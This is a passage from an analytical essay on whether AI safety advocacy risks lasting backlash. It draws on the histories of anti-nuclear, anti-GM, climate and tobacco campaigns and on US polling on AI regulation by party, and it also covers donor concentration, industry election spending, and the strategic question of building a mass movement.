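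Opinion on nuclear power looks easier to move, at least briefly. After Three Mile Island, opposition to new plants varied by 40 points depending on how much assurance about safety pollsters included in their questions. In a 2025 survey, Bisconti showed people a graph of how steadily different power sources run. The share who strongly favoured nuclear energy rose from 29 to 44 percent, and opposition fell from 28 to 15 percent. Bisconti measured these shifts immediately and did not test whether they lasted, but they suggest that many people's views on nuclear power are not settled.

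### Golden Rice

The dispute over Golden Rice produced the most serious accusation against the anti-GM movement. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues described a rice they had modified to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to the World Health Organization, vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months. Greenpeace opposed the rice, saying that varied diets and vitamin supplements were better remedies and that companies were using it to win acceptance for other GM crops.

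On 30 June 2016, more than a hundred Nobel laureates published a letter urging Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, especially Golden Rice. They asked how many poor people must die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace answered that nobody was blocking the rice, which was still unavailable after more than twenty years of research.

That answer was partly true in 2016. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover reported that year that breeders in the Philippines had not yet produced a version that yielded as well as the rice that farmers already grew. But opponents had also caused delay. Protesters tore up a Philippine field trial in 2013, and the movement had campaigned for the strict approval rules that made every GM crop slow and expensive to develop.

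The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over about a decade because of the delay. That estimate depends on the rice having been ready for farmers in the early 2000s, but the breeders' later difficulties make this doubtful. Farmers and families would also have had to choose it over the white rice they knew.

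Greenpeace's responsibility became clearer after the Philippines approved Golden Rice for cultivation in 2021. Greenpeace and a farmers' group, MASIPAG, challenged the approval in court. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, ruling that scientists had not settled whether the rice was safe. The laureates' letter may have hurt Greenpeace's reputation, but it did not stop the organization from winning this case eight years later.

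### Later costs to the movements

Critics similarly accuse anti-nuclear groups of having increased pollution and greenhouse gas emissions. In the 1970s many leading environmentalists openly preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a temporary fuel. Utilities that closed reactors have often burned more fossil fuel to replace them. Makarin and colleagues cite research that puts the cost of Germany's closures after Fukushima at three to eight billion euros a year, as power stations burned more fossil fuel and polluted the air. After an American nuclear plant closed in 2012, according to another study they cite, natural gas replaced its output and carbon dioxide emissions rose.

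Makarin and colleagues estimate that air pollution resulting from the decline in reactor construction after Chernobyl has taken 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. They warn readers not to take the number literally. The U.S. figure is especially doubtful because American utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978, eight years before Chernobyl. They also blame fossil fuel interests for much of the political opposition to nuclear power, so even an accurate total would not measure the harm that protesters did.

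Some prominent campaigners changed sides. Mark Lynas, a British writer who had helped to destroy GM crops, apologized in a speech to farmers in January 2013 and has also defended nuclear power. Stephen Tindale, a former director of Greenpeace UK, came to support both technologies. Patrick Moore, an early leader of Greenpeace, later promoted nuclear power for an industry-funded group. These defections gave supporters of the technologies persuasive speakers, because people may trust a former campaigner more than a company.

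None of this shows that the movements lost members or income. A small loss would be hard to detect at an organization such as Greenpeace, which also campaigns on whaling, oil and plastic. The greatest recent threat to its finances came from protests against an oil pipeline. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace organizations to pay more than $660 million over those protests, though a judge later cut the award roughly in half.

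In the clearest measure of public trust, Bisconti's respondents rated anti-nuclear groups among the worst sources of accurate information about nuclear energy. Social media and elected officials also scored badly. Bisconti reports that anti-nuclear groups have rated badly for years, so a recent change of opinion about reactors probably did not cause their low rating. Three months after the Three Mile Island accident, the share of Americans favourable to the anti-nuclear movement had risen by only 4 points.

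Local activists kept protesting after they won. Piazza and Perretti compared 341 anti-nuclear protests between 1960 and 1995 with utilities' decisions about nearby reactors. Each cancelled reactor within 100 miles of a county was associated with 27 percent more anti-nuclear protest there, and each completed one with 14 percent less. Protests about other causes rose slightly after a reactor opened, so some defeated activists may have moved on to new issues. Utilities may also have cancelled reactors where they expected more protest, which would exaggerate the effect of victory. The data end in 1995, before climate change led many people to support nuclear power, so they can't be used to test whether the anti-nuclear movement lost support later.

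The movements' loss of influence is easier to see. In 2016 Pacific Gas & Electric agreed with Friends of the Earth, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups to close Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant, by 2025. In 2022 the state legislature voted to keep it open for another five years. The EU adopted its gene-editing law in 2026 over the objections of anti-GM groups. But both decisions can be explained without anger at the campaigners, since California's politicians feared blackouts and the EU wanted crops that could cope with drought and pests.

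Some groups have avoided further damage by changing their position. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of nuclear safety since the 1970s, backed aid for safe but unprofitable reactors in 2018. Finland's Green party dropped its opposition to nuclear power in 2022. A group that does this may lose older supporters, but it no longer has to defend a policy that many people now regret.

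### The charge of overregulation

Critics of safety campaigns often cite nuclear power and GM food as proof that such campaigns lead to overregulation. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* says that the anti-nuclear movement "effectively destroyed civilian nuclear power in America" and that opposition to genetic engineering slowed useful farming. On this view, campaigners exaggerate a risk, frightened voters demand strict rules, and the rules block a technology that would have saved more lives than it took. Few people notice the loss, because it consists of power plants that utilities never built and crops that farmers never grew.

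The history of nuclear costs supports only part of this argument. Safety rules made reactors more expensive, but so did poor management, and falling demand would have left many reactors without customers anyway. *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, says that the effects of rules are hard to separate from those of management and design. It also says that no one knows whether the stricter rules were worth their cost.

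Some of the rules followed real accidents. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through a room full of cables, which gave regulators good reason to demand better fire protection. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that any strong safety culture in the American industry began with protesters who learned enough engineering and law to find faults in particular plants. If so, critics cannot treat the industry's good safety record as proof that the rules were unnecessary. But safety rules can increase danger if they stop companies from replacing old equipment. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept older reactors running after Chernobyl, and that such reactors had more accidents.

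The charge is stronger for GM food. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no good evidence that the GM crops on sale were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. The crops did have drawbacks, as the review also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious farming problem. Still, fear of eating them was a weak reason to halt approvals for more than five years.

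Campaigners can reply that people are entitled to refuse a food for reasons other than safety, such as religion or dislike of the companies that sell it. Those reasons justify labels, which let each shopper decide, but they are a much weaker case for a ban on growing the crop, which takes the choice away from farmers and from shoppers who would have bought it.

Critics also choose cases where the technology later looked safer or more useful than campaigners had claimed. Tobacco campaigners used many of the same methods against a deadly product, and regulators acted too slowly. Nuclear power and GM food show that a safety campaign can help impose costly restrictions and keep them in place for decades, but two cases chosen for that outcome cannot show how often it happens.

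## Signs of each harm in AI safety

By late 2026, Democrats and Republicans disagreed more than before about how worrying AI is, but majorities of both still wanted the government to regulate it. This growing disagreement is the best evidence that any of the four harms has begun in AI safety, though the change of president in 2025 probably contributed more to it than any bill that campaigners pushed. AI safety groups have also had disputes over access, and their largest donor has pulled back from some areas, but neither followed a clear policy defeat. Most of the evidence is less than two years old, and some dates only from September 2026, so it is too early to call any of these harms lasting.

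### Support for regulation by party

In October 2026, two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other pollsters have found similar majorities. In 2025, 80 percent of people told Gallup they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security than develop AI as fast as possible. In September 2026, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

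The parties agree most closely on specific rules. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked voters about several of them, and Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports gaps between the parties of five points or less. The parties can differ more on questions about worry. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in a poll that ended on 1 June. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the answers to a similar question from a late September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre. A few days before that poll, YouGov asked people how serious they thought the risks of AI were (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

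| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 points | Tech.co |
| Don't build powerful AI until it is controllable | 2026 | 84% | 83% | 1 point | Tech.co |
| Keep safety rules even if development slows | 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 points | Gallup |
| Want more regulation of AI | October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points | Navigator Research |
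| AI is advancing too quickly | June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 points | YouGov |
| AI is developing too quickly | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points | YouGov |

Some of these differences come from how the questions were worded. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that about 85 percent of both Republicans and Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. The September figures include only people who thought the risks "very serious". The parties may therefore agree that AI is risky and differ mainly in how strongly they feel about it.

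The two polls on the pace of AI suggest a more recent change. Between June and September, the share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast fell by 12 points, while the Democratic share rose by 5. Between the two polls, on 14 September, Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Republicans may have followed his lead, but the polls used different samples and questions, so part of the 12-point fall may not reflect a change in opinion. Three weeks after the remark, 61 percent of Republicans still told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation.

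### Changes since 2021

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. The Pew Research Center has asked people whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited. The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025, while the share of Republicans fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50 percent (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Worry that AI might end humanity followed a similar pattern. It rose from 42 percent of liberals in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

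As on climate change, the gap widened mainly because worry rose on the left, which does not harm the movement. A policy fight also probably did not cause much of the fall in Republican concern. The largest such fight between 2023 and 2025 was over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and few Republicans outside California would have heard of it.

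The change of president is a better explanation, because confidence in the government moved in opposite directions in the two parties. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. People seem to have been judging whoever was in charge. The parties also diverged in their views of AI companies. In 2024, about 60 percent of each party doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026 this had changed to 53 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats. Several technology executives had allied themselves with Trump in the meantime, which may have affected both groups.

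If confidence depends on who is president, some of these changes should reverse under a Democratic president. They would then be a poor measure of lasting harm to the movement.

### The limits of public support

Support for AI rules weakens when people have to weigh them against competition with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents still divided over whether the United States should slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports that in April most voters had preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, but that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats.

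The parties also disagree about working with other governments. Fox News (2026) reported in May that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. This disagreement matters most for campaigners who want a global halt to more powerful models, since they would need other countries to agree.

A halt also has less support than some polls suggest. An organizer at PauseAI US called a pause "broadly popular" in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, more than 80 percent of respondents in each party agreed that companies should not build powerful AI until they can control it. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of development, only 30 percent chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while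 47 percent chose slowing down. Many people who support a pause when asked only about that seem to prefer something milder when given the choice.

Few voters have had to defend a position on AI. In Navigator Research's polling, only 7 percent named it among their top five issues for the government in December 2025. The share reached 21 percent by October 2026, but three times as many named inflation and the cost of living. As AI becomes more important in elections, party leaders will have more reason to tell voters where they stand.

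### Party leaders and election spending

Neither party had a clear lead on AI before the 2026 midterm elections. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led 42 percent to 40 on who would handle AI better, a difference within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI.

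People still split along party lines when a question names politicians. In a survey described in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 73 percent of Democrats but 8 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was about ten points narrower than the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy.

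Republican voters had not fully adopted Trump's position by September 2026. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken just after his "hoax" remark, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were unsure about it. Among Democrats, 86 percent disapproved of his AI policy.

On AI regulation, Trump's administration is further from voters than the two parties' voters are from each other. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* attributes the ban's removal to opposition from the populist right, including Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Yet only 16 percent of voters,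 and 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, most voters said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that both the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

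The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, is the proposal most likely to make AI safety look like a Democratic cause. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a progressive Democratic congressman from Texas. The magazine Reason reported that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. We can't yet measure the bill's effect on Republican opinion, because Congress has not passed it and Trump called AI fears a hoax the same month it was introduced.

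Some of the proposals have Republican sponsors. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing program. As long as Republicans like Hawley and Blackburn support some rules, other Republicans can do so without appearing to join the Democrats.

Industry money could discourage politicians in both parties. In August 2025 a network of political action committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million, Transformer reports. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it promises to oppose candidates who reject its "pro-AI agenda". Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state AI safety bill. That choice suggests the network was reacting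 to campaigners' push for state laws. Large companies would probably have spent on elections anyway, so only part of this opposition is a backlash cost.

Trump softened his language in the autumn, telling Reuters in early November "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. That makes it easier for Republicans to support a modest rule without contradicting him. But he did not commit to any particular rule, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His shift offsets little of the pressure from industry spending, but it shows that Republicans have not yet settled on a position against all AI rules. Three months of changing statements is too short a record to tell which position will last.

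### "Safety" and "doomer"

Voters still like the word "safety", even though some governments have dropped it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the American equivalent a few months later. But in *Trump and AI*, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans said they prioritized safety over innovation. Opponents use "doomer" as an insult for people who warn of catastrophe, and Rothschild reports that Trump attacked "doomers" in September 2026. There seems to be no good polling on what the public thinks of the word.

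### Access to governments and companies

The best test of access after a defeat comes from California, where campaigners were working with Governor Newsom again within a year. After vetoing SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice on regulating advanced AI. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the youth-led advocacy group Encode sponsored them. SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have, so campaigners regained access but did not get everything they had wanted.

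Access to the Trump administration is harder to judge. Leicht, a policy writer, says that senior officials watch who funds AI safety groups and readily dismiss advice they can link to the major donors, but he does not name the officials or give an example. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, publicly expressed similar suspicions in October 2025, accusing the AI company Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But officials who oppose regulation would have reason to ignore its supporters whoever funded them. Many of the groups also had close ties to the Biden administration, and those ties would have become less useful after 2024 anyway.

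Leicht fears that a mass movement would further reduce AI safety experts' access. He argues that protesters' mistakes would damage the reputation of researchers and policy groups, especially if the same donors funded them all. Legislators might also stop believing that public opposition to the industry was spontaneous. He accepts that radical groups can help moderates when the public sees the two as separate, but doubts that this would happen in AI safety.

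Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that radical tactics can help or harm the wider movement. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but based on its research, her organization credits the group with drawing attention to home insulation, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. Violence can tarnish a whole movement. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist associated with the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. No public evidence shows that other groups lost meetings with companies or officials because of the incident.

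In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticized it, according to NBC News, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for one of the groups, Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of SB 53. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics.

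The timing fits Calvin's account, because OpenAI was resisting state regulation when it sent the subpoenas. The brief gives OpenAI some reason to question Encode, but it does not explain why OpenAI would need messages about a state bill. The subpoena did not keep Encode out of state politics, and Newsom signed SB 53 the following month. But a small group still has to spend time and pay legal fees to answer a subpoena, and other groups may keep quiet to avoid one.

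In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported that the researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

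The dismissals are weak evidence of backlash because neither OpenAI nor the researchers say that a campaign for regulation prompted them. If the researchers are right, outside evaluators may have lost useful contacts, and the remaining staff may be more careful about what they share. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals were a disciplinary matter, and we can infer little from them about access.

Public opinion gives politicians some reason to keep listening to outside experts. Navigator Research asked people to pick up to three groups they would most trust to regulate AI. Forty-eight percent chose independent experts outside government and the industry, and 21 percent chose AI companies.

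### Donors and money from AI companies

AI safety groups depend heavily on one couple's money. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated at the end of 2024 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures gives most of this money on the advice of Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. If a foundation that supplies half of a field's money cuts those grants by a fifth, the field loses a tenth of its income unless other donors make up the difference.

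In June 2024 Good Ventures said it would stop funding several smaller areas, but it did not withdraw from AI safety as a whole. Moskovitz explained in online comments that controversial grants took up his and his wife's attention and hurt their reputation, besides using their money. Todd's list of what Good Ventures had stopped funding included right-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems might be sentient, and groups in the rationalist community, where many of the early arguments about AI risk developed.

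This was a donor retreat, because reputational risk prompted it, but it probably was not a backlash cost, since Good Ventures announced it three months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX is a more likely influence. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to AI safety, and his conviction for fraud embarrassed other donors and the groups they supported. The retreat may still make other harms worse. The movement may find it harder to persuade Republicans that AI safety is not a Democratic cause if conservative think tanks have less money.

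A second retreat could follow if donors take Leicht's advice. He urges them to clearly dissociate themselves from attempts to build a popular movement, so that controversy over protests does not damage their other projects. Donors who did so would abandon one tactic but still fund research and policy work. Protest groups would lose money because donors feared a backlash, before any defeat had occurred.

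Wealth from AI companies may soon make the field less dependent on Good Ventures. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and each of its seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, according to Fortune. They don't have to give the money to AI safety, but several have worked in the field or supported it for years. The OpenAI Foundation, which received about a quarter of OpenAI in a 2025 restructuring, has promised $25 billion for health research and making society more resilient to AI. Even a small share of these sums would be large compared with what AI safety groups have received so far.

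This money creates a conflict of interest, because the donors' wealth depends on companies that the groups want governments to restrain. A pause on developing more powerful models would probably reduce the value of the shares that paid for the grants. Groups might therefore avoid calling for a pause, or criticize Anthropic less than its competitors, without any donor asking them to. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complained to Transformer that some people in AI safety already treat certain companies as "good guys", although he thinks all the leading developers are endangering the public.

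The existing donors have this conflict too. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large funder of AI safety, were both early investors in Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and competes with Leading the Future. The movement can use that money to answer its opponents, but the donation also makes it easier for them to argue, as Sacks did, that AI safety rules serve one company's interests.

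## Which precedent fits AI safety

People who use an earlier fight to predict what will happen to AI safety are arguing by analogy. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI safety shares the features that made a harm last in the earlier case.
2. Those features caused the harm to last.
3. No difference between the cases would stop the same features from having the same effect.

If all three are true, an AI safety movement that provokes a similar backlash can expect similarly lasting harm. The premises resemble the tests that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed for analogies in science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). The entry also describes a 1785 argument by Thomas Reid that fails these tests. Reid reasoned that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons,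 but he had no evidence that any of these features had produced life on Earth. Climate change and AI likewise both worry scientists and cross borders, but these similarities are relevant to backlash only if they help explain why Republican hostility to climate policy lasted.

An analogy can lead to a correct prediction before anyone knows why it holds. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, guessed that metal points would attract lightning too, and could then test the guess by experiment. A movement cannot test the effects of a defeat in advance, so it has to rely on causal claims drawn from a few cases. Those cases can give stronger evidence that a defeat could make AI safety a partisan cause than that it would stay one for sixteen years.

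### Comparing the cases

| Feature | Climate, 2009 | Nuclear power | GM food | Tobacco, 1998 | AI safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment | Parties already far apart | Moderate gap, no loyalty test | Almost no gap in the US | Split vote, but many Republican dissenters | Growing gap in worry, majorities of both parties for rules |
| Visibility of harm | Gradual, mostly in the future | Rare but dramatic accidents | No proven harm from eating it | More than 400,000 US deaths a year | Some visible incidents, but the worst feared harm has not happened |
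| Industry concentration | Many companies in several industries | Few reactor makers, many utilities | Few seed companies | Four main manufacturers | Few leading developers |
| Donor concentration | A few large foundations | No comparable data | No comparable data | One dominant foundation | One couple gave over half in 2024 |
| International rivalry | Disputes over who should cut emissions | Concern about energy supply | Trade dispute | Little | Strong, mainly between the US and China |
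| Who carries the stigma | The policy and its advocates | The technology and its makers | The technology and its makers | The companies | Both the companies and the "doomers" |

The evidence for a causal effect is strongest for party alignment, because the parties had divided before the climate fight but not before the tobacco fight. On this feature, AI safety looks more like tobacco in 1998 than climate in 2009, and it may look most like climate in the early 1990s, when Republican politicians could still have taken either side.

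The concentration of the AI industry could help or hurt efforts to regulate it. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while only a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen or two governments matter for advanced AI. A government can negotiate with a few companies, and one may break ranks, as Philip Morris did. But a few rich companies can also agree quickly to pay for a campaign against a bill.

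AI developers are also unusually willing to admit that their product is dangerous. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* reports that many people who build AI acknowledge the problem, while few people in the fossil fuel industry did for much of the climate movement's history. That could help safety campaigners keep some access to companies after a defeat. But the climate campaigner's essay also notes that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, and politicians who accept that AI is dangerous can still oppose limits for the sake of such benefits.

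None of the four cases involved a rivalry like the one with China over AI. In 1997 senators objected to a climate treaty that would have left developing countries such as China free to pollute, but they were not trying to win a race for a strategic technology. Rivalry could prolong a backlash by letting opponents describe every later proposal as a gift to China.

### Allies in both parties

Jeffrey Heninger thinks AI safety resembles climate policy in the 1980s, when most people had not yet made up their minds. His most important advice in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* is to form alliances in both parties. He says campaigners should get to know staff who work for Democratic and Republican legislators, and analysts at liberal and conservative think tanks. He argues that these personal relationships often matter more than ideology.

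Heninger also tells campaigners not to give up on one party once a divide appears, because the divide can still widen. Al Gore might have limited the partisan effect of his 2006 film by working with a Republican who supported climate policy, such as John McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger. Heninger warns against flawed bills, which give opponents an easy target, and against taking positions on unrelated controversies. He sees more room for unusual alliances in local politics, where voters get fewer signals from national parties. He admits that learning too much from one movement is risky.

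*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* puts more of the blame on opponents. It argues that bipartisan support is unstable because hostile groups will work to destroy it, as fossil fuel companies did by portraying climate policy as a left-wing cause, and that campaigners make this easier when they comment on housing or the Middle East. The essay compares them to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, which would lead people to doubt the warning.

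*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* challenges Heninger's history. It finds little evidence that environmentalists' own choices caused the partisan divide, and it criticizes Heninger for not working out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The review suggests that partisanship was inevitable once climate policies seriously threatened fossil fuel companies, because both sides were strong enough to win over a major party. If so, the risk of AI safety becoming partisan depends less on how campaigners behave than on how much they ask for. A law that makes companies publish safety plans is a small burden, but a halt to more powerful models would threaten their main business and might become partisan even with allies in both parties.

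One critic of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argued that AI safety should join the left, which already distrusts AI companies, instead of courting both parties, because the right favours industry and military power. The essay's defender answered that many on the left think AI is a scam that doesn't work, so they reject the idea that it could be powerful enough to be catastrophic. The defender also named Republicans who have said they are worried about AI, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis.

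Polls show that Republicans and Democrats both want safety tests for AI, but broad support for particular rules won't necessarily prevent a partisan divide. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* describes how American policymakers and experts once treated gun control mainly as crime prevention. In 1977 the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and the issue became deeply partisan, even though voters in both parties still agree on some measures, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

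### The cost of partisanship outside the United States

Critics of the climate comparison say it treats an American problem as a universal one. In 2021 the Pew Research Center surveyed 17 rich countries and found no significant partisan gap on climate in seven of them, according to AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other. Countries where people saw strong conflict between parties in general were no more likely to divide over climate. A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* cited polling in which supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist British party, split almost evenly over climate action.

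The critics add that partisanship has done less damage to the climate than people assume. By the time Second Thoughts made its comparison, solar panels cost about 1/400 of what they had in 1975, and solar power was cheaper than coal. Companies and governments could therefore cut emissions without American Republicans' agreement.

This is a good reply about climate but a weaker one about AI. Clean energy spread partly because it became cheaper, and Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever have that advantage over unsafe AI. If it doesn't, rules will have to make companies accept the extra cost, and a hostile party can block rules. American politics also matters more for AI. The United States emits little more than a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases but is home to most of the leading AI developers, so a partisan divide there could do more harm to AI safety than it has done to the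 climate.

The reply does limit what can be predicted from the precedent. Campaigners in London or Seoul have little reason, based on it, to expect an American-style divide at home, though the divide in Washington could still hurt them.

### Whether to build a mass movement

Leicht warns that a popular movement would tie AI safety to demands that soon go out of date. Researchers are still learning which rules would help. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, its demand would be unworkable now. A small group of experts can change its proposals quickly, but members of a mass movement often see changing its demand as betrayal. The Brexit campaign united people with very different grievances behind one demand, and its organizers could not easily have moved that support to another issue.

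AI safety campaigners also lack a simple measure of success, because nobody can directly see whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Leicht expects people with more tangible complaints, about jobs or big corporations, to take over the movement. Politicians could then satisfy it with rules that do little for safety. He prefers small groups that speak for particular constituencies, such as artists, workers or young people.

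The history of cap-and-trade only partly supports Leicht. Environmental groups did become allied with one party and its other causes. But insiders ran the 2009 campaign, negotiating with large companies and members of Congress much as he recommends, and the backlash came anyway. Skocpol and other critics thought the campaign had too little popular support.

*Notes from the other existential risk* draws the opposite lesson from climate. It borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system. Climate campaigners had storms and policy proposals for years, but no large movement until school strikes and lawsuits brought in people who were not climate experts. The essay argues that AI safety also lacks such a movement.

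A broad movement may need a shared goal, however. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement's mix of tactics works because its members agree on slowing and reversing the rise in temperature. AI's critics, who include Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers who fear human extinction, do not yet have such a goal. Its absence supports Leicht's prediction that a movement would drift, but not his fear that it would leave AI safety worse off than if nobody had organized. The climate case can't settle whether that fear is justified, because the movement's insiders and its protesters were both active while the parties moved apart.

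### Protests that restricted a technology

Harrison uses GM food and nuclear power to argue that protesters can restrain a profitable technology. He is answering Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press always spread eventually. Harrison thinks these are the wrong comparisons because individual inventors developed many of those technologies, while a few large corporations are building advanced AI amid a rivalry between states. He looks instead at technologies whose commercial and strategic value was similar to AI's and that people wanted to restrain for similar reasons.

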